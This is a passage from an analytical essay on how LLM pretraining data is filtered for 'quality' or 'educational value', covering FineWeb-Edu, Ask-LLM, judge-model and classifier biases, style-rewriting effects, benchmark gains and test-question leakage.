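The condition also doesn't distinguish between using hateful words and quoting them. A racist pamphlet, a court judgment that quotes it and the memoir of a man it was aimed at all contain racist content. The list ends in "etc.", so what else counts depends on the judging model. Because the score is a single number, a developer can't tell from a low score whether the page was offensive, badly formatted or dull.

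Hugging Face at least partly separated the decision about what is harmful from the decision about what is good. It removed adult sites with a blocklist of web addresses before any quality scoring, and its educational prompt doesn't mention harm. Anyone who objects to the blocklist can change it without changing the definition of quality.

### Writing that does not set out to teach

The wording of these descriptions lets us only predict how a judging model would rate other kinds of writing, since the model may rate text higher than its instructions call for.

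FineWeb's documentation happens to include a good test case. Its sample record is a few sentences about a peanut-flavoured cream set on jam, which a chef called Tony suggested finishing with crushed peanuts. This is ordinary practical talk, in which somebody made something and is passing on a tip. FineWeb-Edu's ladder offers it one point at best, unless cookery is an educational topic, and Apple's college student has no class to use it in. Ask-LLM's wording suits it much better, because the text is tidy and harmless and contains usable knowledge in the plainest sense. (Recipes did in fact make up a smaller share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb.)

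It is harder to predict how fiction would score. Children read stories at school, but FineWeb-Edu's criteria are about information, concepts and structured learning, so a story would have to pass as a lesson. Apple's original question gives fiction its best chance, since humanities students are assigned novels and "engaging" describes the good ones. "Engaging" is also the only word in the three prompts that leaves much room for humor. FineWeb-Edu's top score requires a page to be "devoid of any non-educational" content, which would seem to count against a funny aside in an otherwise excellent lesson.

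Much of the value of testimony comes from who is speaking. A diary of a month in hospital or an eyewitness account of a flood may contain little that a teacher would call a key concept. A historian's summary of a hundred such diaries would score higher than any one of them, even though it is based entirely on them.

Religious writing divides in a similar way. A page that explains Ramadan to outsiders suits a school lesson, while a sermon or a prayer is written for believers who aren't reading it to study. A filter could therefore keep plenty of text about religion but remove most of the text in which people practise it.

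Argument gets some credit, because the fifth point on FineWeb-Edu's scale mentions detailed reasoning. But the prompt is written for explanations of a subject, and a columnist is usually trying to win an argument. None of the three prompts includes sound argument or fairness to the other side as a criterion. An essay that hides its partisanship behind a textbook style would probably score higher than an openly partisan one.

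None of the descriptions mentions dialect, so its effect on a text's score depends on how the judging model interprets phrases like "clear and consistent writing style." Schools have traditionally taught the standard form of a language and corrected other forms, so a model told to think about educational standards may treat dialect as a fault. Adding a sentence to the description could instruct the model not to penalize dialect.

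### Three senses of quality

Part of the trouble is that "quality" has at least three meanings here.

Text is good as writing when it is well crafted, with clear, vivid or funny sentences and a form that suits its purpose. It can also be good for a reader because it teaches, warns or comforts them, which depends on who the reader is. A leaflet about when to take a medicine has no literary merit but may be very valuable to someone who takes that medicine.

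The third sense is usefulness for training a model. For a page *x*, it could be written as:

usefulness of *x* = *T*(model trained on *D* and *x*) − *T*(model trained on *D* alone)

*D* is the rest of the training data and *T* is the model's score on some test. The formula doesn't refer to prose or to a human reader. Its result depends on *D* and *T* as well as on the page. The tenth copy of a brilliant essay adds almost nothing, while a dull page on a subject that *D* barely covers may add a lot, and a different *T* can reverse the ranking. One page's effect is far too small to measure, so developers compare large batches of text.

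A page of spam is low quality in all three senses, but a page that somebody would want to read can be good in one sense and poor in another. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes some documents as "relatively low-quality but still useful", because much of what a model encounters in the world will be messy. A misspelt complaint to a phone company is poor writing and of little use to most readers, but a model that will answer such complaints may benefit from training on many of them.

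Apple and FineWeb-Edu use judging models to assess whether a text would be good for a student, which is the second sense of quality. FineWeb-Edu also includes some criteria from the first sense, such as a consistent style. Of the three, only Ask-LLM has a question in the third sense, but the next sentence of its prompt replaces that question with criteria about formatting, knowledge and decency.

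### Do developers mean only usefulness?

Developers have a good reply to most of these criticisms. Those at Hugging Face, for example, can filter for "educational" pages without believing that a worksheet is better than a novel, because training on pages that a judging model rates as educational produces better models. If another word worked better, developers would use that instead.

Kong and colleagues say that data filtering aims to find the best subset to train on, and that researchers typically measure "best" by a trained model's benchmark results. Penedo and colleagues call FineWeb's design "primarily empirical". *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* says that this kind of filtering assumes educational text is useful, and describes the classifier as a proxy. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), which studies reference-set classifiers, puts "higher-quality" in quotation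 marks when it means only that a page resembles the chosen examples.

The reply is mostly convincing as an account of the developers' motives, but much weaker as an account of the filters. Apple gave Llama-2-chat a question about a student, not about a page's effect on a future model, which Llama-2-chat couldn't have predicted anyway. The developers' interest in usefulness can affect the result only when they compare descriptions by training models on the pages each one selects, and they have compared only a narrow range of descriptions. Apple's three wordings all mention a student, and Hugging Face compared scoring formats. Neither paper reports trying a description based on, for example, honesty or vividness. The experiments therefore support filtering for "educational" text over no further filtering, but they don't show whether it works better than other ideas of good text.

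The developers also use "quality" in more than one sense. While building FineWeb, Hugging Face removed from a 2013 snapshot the pages that also appeared in later ones. It then trained one model on the remaining text and another on text it had removed. The model trained on the remaining text did worse, and Penedo and colleagues concluded that this text was of worse quality. They then "confirmed this by visual inspection", finding more adverts, incoherent keyword lists and bad formatting. If quality meant only usefulness for training, the test scores would have been enough to establish it. They treated the scores and the look of the pages as evidence of the same thing, which is reasonable when the pages are full of adverts.

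Held's pipeline, built for an open project called Marin, measures quality separately from usefulness. It sorts documents into five quality bands and 40 topics, which makes 200 groups. The team then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to estimate how often a model should train on text from each group. Most of this work was necessary because the quality bands don't measure how useful the text is for training.

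Some papers use the educational score itself as a measure of quality. *From Data to Device* describes rephrasing German pages that score just below the cut-off to raise their quality, which makes sense if quality lies largely in how a page presents its contents. *It's All Training* (2026) runs FineWeb-Edu's classifier on 100 English documents from each of six collections and calls the result an "independent evaluation of data quality". SYNTH, the paper's own collection of model-written text, averaged 2.23 out of 5, which is below FineWeb-Edu's own cut-off, and Common Corpus averaged 1.49. These scores measure how closely the documents match what Llama 3 thought suitable for a primary school, and are not based on any training run.

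The same thing happens where usefulness is hard to measure. For languages with few benchmarks, *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) checks whether its quality classifiers score synthetic, encyclopedia-like text, which it treats as higher quality, above ordinary web pages. It also checks the classifiers' scores against ratings from three language models that use a prompt like FineWeb-Edu's. Hugging Face had chosen that school-level prompt two years earlier to stop one judging model from favouring research abstracts.

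A developer who uses only the third sense still has to choose *T*, and so still has to decide what text is for. Apple and Hugging Face both tested their models on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions from 57 subjects, and ARC, a set of school science questions. A description written around a student has an obvious advantage when the test is an exam. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say that they could test only on academic benchmarks, and that tests closer to how people now use language models might be more reliable. The benchmarks in both projects have a model choose an answer or supply a short one, so they could not show whether a filter had made the model worse at writing longer text, such as a eulogy.

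## Does the filter do what its description says?

A developer relies on two models to apply the description, and only the judging model receives it. A page can therefore pass because it fits the description, because of how the judging model interpreted the description, or because of some quirk the classifier picked up while learning to copy the judging model.

Suppose that careful people following the description would give page *x* the score *H*(*x*), while the judging model gives it *J*(*x*) and the classifier *C*(*x*). Then:

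*C*(*x*) − *H*(*x*) = [*J*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)] + [*C*(*x*) − *J*(*x*)]

The filter's total error is the judging model's error in applying the description plus the classifier's error in reproducing the judging model's judgments. The F1 scores that developers publish measure only the classifier's error.

*H* is also less solid than the formula makes it look. To get human scores for FineWeb-Edu's description, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, had 15 people rate 511 pages, with three ratings per page. In a pilot, some raters partly misunderstood the task with the written prompt in front of them, so the group added a training session. Even after that, the highest and lowest ratings were at least three points apart on about 14% of pages. On a scale from 0 to 5, a gap that wide always straddles FineWeb-Edu's cut-off of 3, so one rater would have kept the page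 and another would have thrown it out. (The sample had far more high-scoring pages than the web does, which probably made it harder to rate.)

Judging text is still hard when people are asked directly about its usefulness for training. The *DataComp-LM* project asked 16 AI graduate students and professors whether 499 samples belonged in a pretraining set. Each sample had three raters, and all three agreed on 281 samples, or 56%, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses.

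### Rewording the description

Kong and colleagues tested their three wordings, all about a student, with two sizes of Llama-2-chat as the judge. The best and worst wordings led to benchmark averages 0.45 points apart with the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.96 points apart with the 13-billion-parameter model. The group concludes that a more capable judge is more reliable and depends less on the exact wording.

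That may well be right, but three training runs per judge are weak evidence. The paper also gives two different averages, 50.39 and 50.05, for what appears to be the same 13-billion-parameter judge with the same wording. If that 0.34-point difference is random variation between training runs, such variation could also account for most of the 0.45-point spread.

Benchmark averages can miss large differences between selections. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), an Nvidia project, compared the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers picked from one snapshot of Common Crawl. Together, the classifiers picked 11.4 million pages, but they agreed on only 10% of them. Yet models trained on the two kinds of selection averaged 59.0 and 58.4 on the same nine tests. Apple's three wordings could likewise have picked different pages and still produced similar scores. Counting the pages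 the selections shared would have settled this without any training runs.

### Replacing the judging model

Changing the judge made a bigger difference in Apple's experiments. Selection based on the 70-billion-parameter judge raised the test model's average from 48.6 to 51.4, but the 13-billion-parameter judge raised it only to 50.4. The 7-billion-parameter judge lowered it slightly, to 48.1, unsurprisingly, since it approved nearly everything. Showing that judge five worked examples brought the average up to only 48.8.

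The size of the classifier mattered less than the size of the judge. Shrinking the classifier from one billion parameters to 85 million lowered performance by 0.7 points, while shrinking the judge from 70 billion to 7 billion lowered it by 3.3. A small classifier can reproduce a good judge's labels fairly well, but no classifier can learn distinctions that are missing from the labels it is trained on.

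Classifiers trained on ratings from capable judges, by contrast, rank pages in a similar order. Ali and colleagues gave FineWeb-Edu's prompt to three such judges (Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 3.1 24B and Llama 3.3 70B) and trained a classifier on each one's ratings. They compared the classifiers by Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two raters order pages, regardless of how high the scores are. All the correlations were above 0.87, where 1 means identical order.

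The Gemma-based classifier rated pages highest on average and the Llama-based one lowest. These differences came from their judges. A threshold of 3 therefore sets a different standard for each judge, even though the description is the same. Ali and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed percentage of top-ranked pages instead.

Su and colleagues found the same kind of gap in English. They had two other models rate the 460,000 pages that Llama 3 had rated for FineWeb-Edu, using the same scale of educational value, and trained the same type of classifier on each set of ratings. The classifier trained on Mixtral 8x22B's ratings classified 9% of the tokens in the test snapshots as high quality, while the one trained on Nemotron-4 340B's ratings classified 14%. A developer who switched from Mixtral to Nemotron and changed nothing else could end up with about 50% more text.

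Percentile thresholds correct for one judge scoring higher than another overall, but they don't guarantee that both judges keep the same pages. A correlation of 0.87 leaves room for disagreement, and much of the agreement may come from easy cases. Two judges can both put spam at the bottom and a biology lesson at the top while disagreeing about many of the pages near the threshold, where the choice of judge determines which pages are kept.

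### Better understanding or a fixed idea of quality?

Kong and colleagues assume that the larger judge was more consistent across the three wordings because it understood that they meant much the same thing. The judge may instead have learned a general idea of good text during training, and any prompt with a word like "educational" or "helpful" may simply trigger that idea.

Both explanations predict that paraphrasing the description will make little difference. They differ on what happens when a developer changes the standard itself, for example from "suitable for a child" to "useful to an expert".

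| If the judging model... | Same meaning, new wording | A different standard |
|---|---|---|
| follows the description | Few verdicts change | Many verdicts change |
| applies its own idea of quality | Few verdicts change | Few verdicts change |
| struggles with instructions | Many verdicts change | Many change, unpredictably |

Apple's comparison covers only the middle column, so it can't separate the top two rows.

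Research on other kinds of judging gives some idea of what a model might bring to filtering. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) asked DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, to grade 30 texts, from Toni Morrison's *Beloved* to anonymous forum posts. R1 gave most of the literary openings 9 or 10 out of 10 and competent news reports about 6. QwQ, a model from another company, ranked the texts similarly (Spearman correlation 0.805).

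Moëll then damaged five famous passages in controlled ways and had R1 grade each version in five separate runs. Replacing distinctive words with plain synonyms lowered scores by 0.4 points on average. Rewriting a passage in a neutral voice lowered them by 2.3, and breaking up its sentences lowered them by 2.8. R1 had often praised the writers' choice of words in its written reasoning, but word choice affected the scores very little. Developers who use prompts like FineWeb-Edu's, which has the judge justify each score in up to 100 words, may therefore learn little from those justifications about what drove the scores.

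Moëll's result is only partial evidence of what writing a model rates highly when the prompt gives no criteria, because this prompt asked for separate marks for prose, depth, craft, voice and impact, which more or less supplies a theory of good writing. R1 also named the author or work in 6 of the 30 cases, and there were no human grades for comparison.

Judges can also respond to features that their instructions never mention. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) started with pairs of answers, one better than the other. A second model rewrote the worse answer to add a trait, such as length, while trying to preserve its substance. The group then counted how often the judge chose the worse answer. When the rewriting roughly doubled the length, the error rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 24.9% to 58.5%. Cutting the rewritten answers back to about their original length lowered it to 24.6%,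 so the extra length accounted for nearly all of the increase.

The method found a bias called "educational value bias". Rewriting wrong answers to exploit it raised the error rate of another judge, Qwen3-8B, from 36.7% to 45.7%. The paper's starting list also defines sentiment bias, a preference for a positive or negative tone, but the paper doesn't measure its effect separately. In one family of models, Lai and colleagues found 48 biases at 1.5 billion parameters, 27 at 7 billion and 19 at 14 billion, which fits Apple's impression that larger judges are steadier.

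Moëll used short literary and online texts, and Lai and colleagues used pairs of answers to a question. Neither study tested a pretraining filter. A filter rates each page on its own rather than comparing it with another, so the size of the length effect in particular may not carry over.

Some evidence also suggests that models have no fixed idea of quality. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that, in preliminary tests, asking a model to rate a document's overall quality could lead to inconsistent labels. The developers switched to narrower descriptions, such as educational value and toxicity. If models had one settled idea of good text, overall quality should have been the easiest thing for them to rate consistently.

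### Rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia

A classifier learns whatever page features correlate with high scores in its training sample. If most pages that teach something are also written like reference articles, that style predicts the score, and the classifier has no description from which to learn that style is irrelevant. Reference-set classifiers have a related weakness. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* finds that they give most weight to the trusted examples that least resemble ordinary web text.

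*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* tests distilled classifiers directly. The researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to keep every fact, add none, leave names and dates unchanged, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with three classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's own and the two that Su and colleagues had trained on other judges' ratings.

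| Classifier | Judging model behind it | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rewritten pages newly admitted at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama 3 70B | 1.19 | 1.49 | About 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | Mixtral 8x22B | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.18 | 1.59 | About 5% |

(The paper's abstract gives the figure for FineWeb-Edu as about 7%.) FineWeb-Edu keeps a little under 9% of FineWeb's text, so newly admitting even 6% of pages would be a very large change, although the average score rises by only 0.3 points on a scale of 0 to 5. The researchers also used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to score 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and the average rose in every area.

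One example is a chatty review of a chocolate and rose tea, which originally scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which contains the words "a user recently prepared a cup of tea", scored 2.76, which rounds up to 3 and gets the page into FineWeb-Edu. The rewrite didn't make the review any more relevant to a school curriculum. A post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79 after the rewrite added headings and a third-person summary, but that was still too low to pass. The score of a worksheet on binary code, which was already written for teachers, hardly changed (4.17 to 4.15).

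Some of the increase is legitimate. FineWeb-Edu's description gives credit for coherence and a clear, consistent style, so a tidier page ought to score somewhat higher. The rewriting also changed more than style. The new version of the worksheet adds a closing sentence that recommends it to educators. The researchers acknowledge that rewriting at this scale must introduce inaccuracies and treat their figures as approximate.

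The study also didn't rewrite the pages in any other style, such as that of a friendly blog, so we can't tell whether the Wikipedia style raised the scores or whether any fluent rewriting by a language model would have. The practical problem is much the same either way, since the tea review still gets through the filter.

To find out whether the fault lay with the classifier or its training ratings, the researchers had master's students rate 100 pages, three students per page, using FineWeb-Edu's prompt as instructions. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers conclude that much of the problem starts with the judging model.

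That conclusion goes further than the evidence.

 

The 100 pages came from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so 0.77 is not an estimate for the web in general. More importantly, Llama's scores could be too high without being affected by style. If Llama added 0.77 to every page's score, the ranking would stay the same and rewriting a page would gain nothing. Llama did not rate the rewritten versions, which would have tested whether style affects its scores.

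Rewriting raised the scores given by all three classifiers in the table, and each classifier learned from a different judge, so a quirk of Llama 3 can't be the whole explanation. All three classifiers were built to find educational text, and all use the same embedding model, Snowflake-Arctic-Embed-M. If that model represents style strongly, any simple classifier built on it could confuse style with content.

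The tea review also bears on whether models apply a fixed standard of quality. Changing its personal voice to a neutral one raised its educational score by more than two points. When Moëll made a similar change to a passage by Virginia Woolf, R1's literary score fell by 5.7. The texts, scales and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but a fixed standard would not easily explain both results. More likely, the description sets the general direction, and the judge and the classifier add biases of their own.

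### Testing each layer

An auditor can examine the description, the judging model and the classifier separately by changing one and holding the others still.

To test the description, the auditor has the same judge rate the same pages under several prompts, some that paraphrase the description and others that ask for something different. The auditor should then measure the overlap between prompts, which is the number of pages that both select divided by the number that at least one selects. Two unrelated filters that each keep 10% of pages would overlap by about 5%, and identical ones by 100%. The auditor should also run one prompt twice, because judges can contradict themselves, as GPT-4o did in the SIEVE experiments. Differences between prompts can't be attributed to the wording if they are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same prompt.

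To test the judging model, the auditor gives the same prompt to a different model and compares how the two judges order the pages and what share each one passes. Human ratings help show which judge is closer to the description. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 100 labelled texts to choose its judge, its prompt and the language of the prompt. A sample of that size can expose a poor judge but can't reliably separate two good ones, because an agreement rate of 80% measured on 100 texts is uncertain by about 8 points either way.

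To test the classifier, the auditor rewrites pages in Wikipedia's style, checks that the facts have survived, and has the classifier, the judging model and people score both versions. If all three scores rise equally, the description itself favors the style. If the classifier's and the judging model's scores rise but people's don't, the preference comes from the judging model. If only the classifier's score rises, the classifier has learned to use style as a shortcut. Rewriting the same pages in a second style would show whether Wikipedia's style matters or whether any machine rewriting raises the score.

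In the reverse test, the auditor keeps a lesson's style but puts mistakes into its content. If the score stays the same, the filter is not checking the facts. Comparing the judge's score with the classifier's shows which stage missed the mistakes.

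## Do models trained on the selected text perform better?

A filter can apply its description of quality incorrectly and still produce a better model, which most developers would accept. The usual test of whether the selected text helps is to train two models, one on the selected pages and one on the collection those pages came from. The training is otherwise the same, including the number of tokens, so a difference in the models' scores comes from the choice of text or from chance.

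Models trained on the selected text score higher. The gain on exam-style tests is too large to be due to chance. On most other tests the gain is small, and on some the models score lower.

| Comparison | Model size | Tokens read by each model | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, 2024 | 1 billion and 7 billion parameters | Equal within each pair | The full corpus, of which the filter dropped 75% | Nine-task average 48.6 to 51.4 (1B) and 58.7 to 59.9 (7B); MMLU 30.0 to 35.5 (7B) |
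| Penedo and colleagues, 2024 | 1.71 billion | 350 billion | FineWeb without the educational filter | MMLU 33 to 37; ARC 46 to 57 |
| Sachdeva and colleagues, 2026 | 800 million | 524 billion | All of C4 | MMLU 40.7 to 44.2 with the top tenth of C4 |
| *From Data to Device*, 2026 | 2.7 billion | 20 billion | German text that had passed only the hand-written rules | Better at a threshold of 2, no further gain at 3 |

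The 2024 scores are out of date, but the gap between the two models in each pair still matters. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets 25% on average, and these small models did not score far above that.

### Where the gains are

Kong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a quarter of their corpus. It matched an otherwise identical model trained on the full corpus while using at most 70% of the training compute, not counting the compute needed to label and score the pages. It gained 5.5 points on MMLU but only 1.2 on the average of nine other tasks.

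The paper also gives the average for seven of the nine tasks, so we can work out the average for the other two, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. Both ask for short factual answers without offering options. On these two tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 30.9 without selection and 30.1 with it. That drop of 0.8 could be chance, and the smaller model had gained about 1.9 points on the same tasks. Still, the larger model improved a lot on exams but not on trivia.

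FineWeb-Edu's results follow the same pattern. Its gains on MMLU and ARC were large and came early. The model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next best public collection on that test, needed about 300 billion. But the average over all eight benchmarks that Penedo and colleagues used rose by only about 2 points. If that average weights the benchmarks equally, their scores rose by a total of about 16 points, and ARC and MMLU account for 15 of them. The other six tests, which mostly cover everyday situations and common sense, must then have changed very little on average. One of them, a set of elementary science questions called OpenBookQA, improved clearly, so some of the rest probably fell.

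The choice of threshold also suggests that stricter filtering did not improve results on every test. The team chose 3 as the best compromise between knowledge tests and others such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene.

Sachdeva and colleagues ran by far the most experiments. They tried 22 ways of choosing text, at five sample sizes and with two sizes of model, which makes 220 pretraining runs. The models belong to the T5 family, an older design that learns by filling gaps in a text. A model that trained on all of C4 read each page about three times, and one that trained on a tenth read each page about 28 times. These are the scores of the 800-million-parameter models, after further training on each kind of task:

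| Test | All of C4 | A random tenth | The tenth most like Wikipedia and books | Ask-LLM's top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 40.7 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| Question answering (half of it ARC) | 73.0 | 71.5 | 65.4 | 78.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 33.6 | 33.6 | 35.0 | 37.1 |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 86.7 | 85.9 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 82.5 | 82.3 | 83.6 | 82.5 |
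| GLUE (easier language understanding) | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.7 | 88.2 |
| Summarizing news | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |

The random tenth is the fairest baseline for Ask-LLM because both models repeated their pages equally often. It also gives a rough idea of the noise. Its pages are no better on average than those in the full dataset, yet the model trained on it scored 1.1 points higher on MMLU, so a one-point difference is weak evidence of better data. Ask-LLM's 6.7-point lead in question answering is much stronger evidence.

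In the bottom three rows, Ask-LLM made no difference. That's still a respectable result for a filter that removed 90% of the text, though further training on a task can even out differences between models. The Wikipedia and books column, which comes from a reference-set classifier, has the highest scores on both language-understanding tests, so a developer who cared only about SuperGLUE would have picked that filter, even though its question-answering score is by far the lowest.

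### A German model trained on rejected text

*From Data to Device* compares six models, one of which was trained only on rejected text. That model performed worst, although it did learn something. Hand-written document rules had removed the text it was trained on, such as pages with too few ordinary German words. The educational description played no part in rejecting those pages, so the result does not show that it correctly identified bad ones.

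The evidence about the description comes from models trained at different thresholds. A threshold of 1 removed about half of the remaining words, but the model did no better than one trained without the educational filter, so the pages with the lowest educational scores did no measurable harm. Raising the threshold to 2 improved results, and raising it to 3 brought no further improvement. Every test in this comparison was a German version of ARC, HellaSwag or MMLU. Even the strictest threshold left enough text to train on 20 billion tokens, but it would not leave enough for a run many times longer.

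The sixth model trained on pages that had scored between 1.5 and 2, after the language model Qwen3-8B had rewritten them as textbook chapters or blog posts. It did about as well as the models trained on pages that had passed a threshold of 2 or 3. The project takes this as a sign that rewriting improves the data, and by its benchmarks it did. But the prompt for blog posts instructed Qwen to make something up from the keywords if a page offered too little context. The scores don't show that the rewritten text is accurate, because either Qwen's own knowledge compensated for the inventions or the tests were not sensitive to them.

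### Better scores without better prediction

Filtering may produce these gains by making the training text more like good text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, an Apple study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this explanation, but only for reference-set classifiers.

The researchers used several reference sets, including OpenOrca (instructions with model-written answers) and KnowledgePile (web text chosen for its subject knowledge). For each set, they built a filter, ran it at several levels of strictness, and trained models of 350 million parameters on the pages it kept. They then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, and how well it predicted the reference set.

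Accuracy generally rose as the filter got stricter, though with a mathematics collection as the reference set, it fell again at the strictest setting. Prediction of the reference set usually improved at first and then got worse, although it should have kept improving if the kept pages were becoming more like that set. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile as reference sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web. The exception was a filter that used ARC-Easy's own questions as its reference set, where stricter filtering improved both measures.

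The cause lies in what such a classifier learns. Let *p*ref(*x*) be how common a kind of page is in the reference set, and *p*web(*x*) how common it is on the web. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives the score:

*s*(*x*) = *p*ref(*x*) / (*p*ref(*x*) + *p*web(*x*))

The classifier ranks pages by the ratio of their frequency in the reference set to their frequency on the web. Suppose general advice makes up 30% of the reference set and 10% of the web, while solved science problems make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The ratios are 3 and 10, so advice scores 0.75 and science problems score 0.91. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter discards all the advice, even though the reference set contains thirty times as much advice as solved science problems. A model trained on the remaining pages will predict advice badly, which lowers its average performance on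 the reference set.

In the study's notation, if a model learned its training text perfectly, its average loss on the reference set would be:

loss = *H*(ref) + KL(ref ‖ kept)

The first term is the unpredictability of the reference text, which no filter can change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the kept text departs from the reference text, and it grows quickly when something common in the reference text is rare or missing in the kept text. The formula is only a guide, because a 350-million-parameter model learns imperfectly, but it fits the researchers' results.

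The researchers checked the explanation by sorting KnowledgePile into ten groups by the classifier's own scores. As filtering got stricter, models predicted the top group steadily better and the bottom group much worse. The top group was also closest to ARC-Easy. Extra training on that group alone improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's ARC-Easy score, while the same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile did not. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* says in its lay summary that the filter unintentionally removes parts of the set it was meant to imitate. Those happened to be the parts less useful for ARC-Easy.

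Another method, importance sampling, aims to match the mix of texts in the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on its selections predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's selections, but were less accurate on ARC-Easy. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, importance sampling also did better on ARC-Easy, so matching the reference set closely helped when that set was also the test.

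The study offers limited evidence for its most surprising claim, that filtered web text can beat the high-quality set itself, even when that set is large enough to train on. No curated set was big enough, so the researchers built a substitute from the 20% of the web that most resembled OpenOrca. They then used that 20% as a new reference set and kept the top 1%. The model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, against 50.1% for the model trained on the 20%. This compares a strict web filter with a loose one, but doesn't test either against a trillion tokens of carefully edited books.

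### What carries over to written descriptions

The argument about ratios does not apply to FineWeb-Edu. Its classifier learned to predict Llama's rating of a page, and that rating does not depend on how common that kind of page is on the web. There is also no reference set for the filter to distort.

The description-based experiments have not shown a split between benchmark scores and prediction either, at least on the kinds of text their descriptions favour. Penedo and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu model predicted Wikipedia and academic papers better than the FineWeb model did. Sachdeva and colleagues tested prediction on a mixture of Wikipedia, news and other web text, and a model trained on Ask-LLM's best 60% of C4 caught up with the full-data model early. Their estimate of a 44% shorter run comes from this result. These results suggest that the filters made models better at predicting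 edited, informative prose.

If a hard threshold removes nearly all of some kind of text, the model has little chance to learn it, however the scores were produced. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse than the one trained on FineWeb at predicting broad collections of web pages and text from Reddit and 4chan.

Apple's researchers also offer a definition of quality that a developer could apply to any filter. They call one collection better "data-conditioned" than another if training on it gives better predictions even of the *other* collection:

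*L*(model trained on clean text, dirty text) ≤ *L*(model trained on dirty text, dirty text)

*L* is the loss on text that neither model has seen. With unlimited data and perfect training, a model trained on clean text could hardly beat one trained on dirty text at predicting dirty text, since dirty text is the best preparation for it. In practice it can, because clean text is easier to learn from. The researchers shuffled the tokens in some documents and found that models trained on collections with less shuffling generally did better, even when tested on collections with more. They did not find this pattern when they filtered with their reference-set classifier. They conclude that this kind of filtering is only "a way to better align with downstream evaluations".

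FineWeb-Edu seems to fail the same test, since models trained on it are worse at predicting text from C4 and similar collections. This isn't a flaw, because a Reddit argument is a different kind of writing, not damaged text like shuffled tokens. But it does mean that FineWeb-Edu is better only for some purposes, and someone has to specify them.

### Test questions in the haystack

Exam scores in particular could also improve because the selected text contains the test questions. Benchmark questions and their answers are all over the web, and a filter that favors educational pages may be especially likely to keep them.

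In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested this while building a family of French and English models at Inria, a French research institute. They added 35 benchmark items to 99,965 web pages from FineWeb. They wrote each item as a page with its question, any answer options and a solution. Fifteen items came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ten from GPQA (very hard science questions). Four classifiers then ranked all 100,000 pages.

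The DCLM classifier, which learned from model-written answers and simple explanations on Reddit, put every MMLU and GSM8K item in its top 5%. If a developer kept only that 5%, such items would become about twenty times as common in the training text:

concentration = share of test items kept / share of all pages kept = 1 / 0.05 = 20

FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the items high, though less consistently than DCLM's. It keeps about 9% of FineWeb, so even if it passed every test item, the concentration would be about eleven times. The group's own classifier did not noticeably favour the items. It too had learned from a language model's ratings, but the description behind them asked about accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness to a general audience. A written description therefore need not favour exam questions, and its wording seems to affect whether it does. (The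 fourth classifier was one used for an early version of the open model OLMo.)

The exact rankings are rough because the experiment used only 35 items. The items were also cleaner than most real leaks, which tend to appear among adverts and menus. The experiment shows what a filter would do if test questions were in the crawl, but it doesn't measure how many the crawl contains.

Godey and colleagues searched the training data of two generations of OLMo for the exact wording of MMLU questions. They found about 1% of the questions in the first and 24% in the second, which used text chosen by the DCLM classifier. One source was a site for engineering students that had published much of MMLU's electrical engineering section, including explanations. The two training sets differed in other ways, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the classifier. Some matches also don't show that the text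 came from MMLU, since a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" could come from anywhere.

It is unclear whether the leaks raised scores. The second-generation OLMo model with 7 billion parameters scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest. But EuroLLM-9B and Mistral-7B, which were not trained on OLMo's data, had similar gaps of 6.4 and 5.4 points. Their training data may have included the same questions from other sources, or the matched questions may be easier.

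HellaSwag shows clearer signs of a leak. Many of its scenes come from the how-to site WikiHow, so a crawl can contain the right continuation even if no one copied the test. A small OLMo model scored 4.3 points higher on WikiHow questions whose text appeared in its training data than on WikiHow questions overall. For seven other models, the difference on the same questions was 0.5 to 2.6 points. Perhaps two of OLMo's 4.3 points came from training on the answers.

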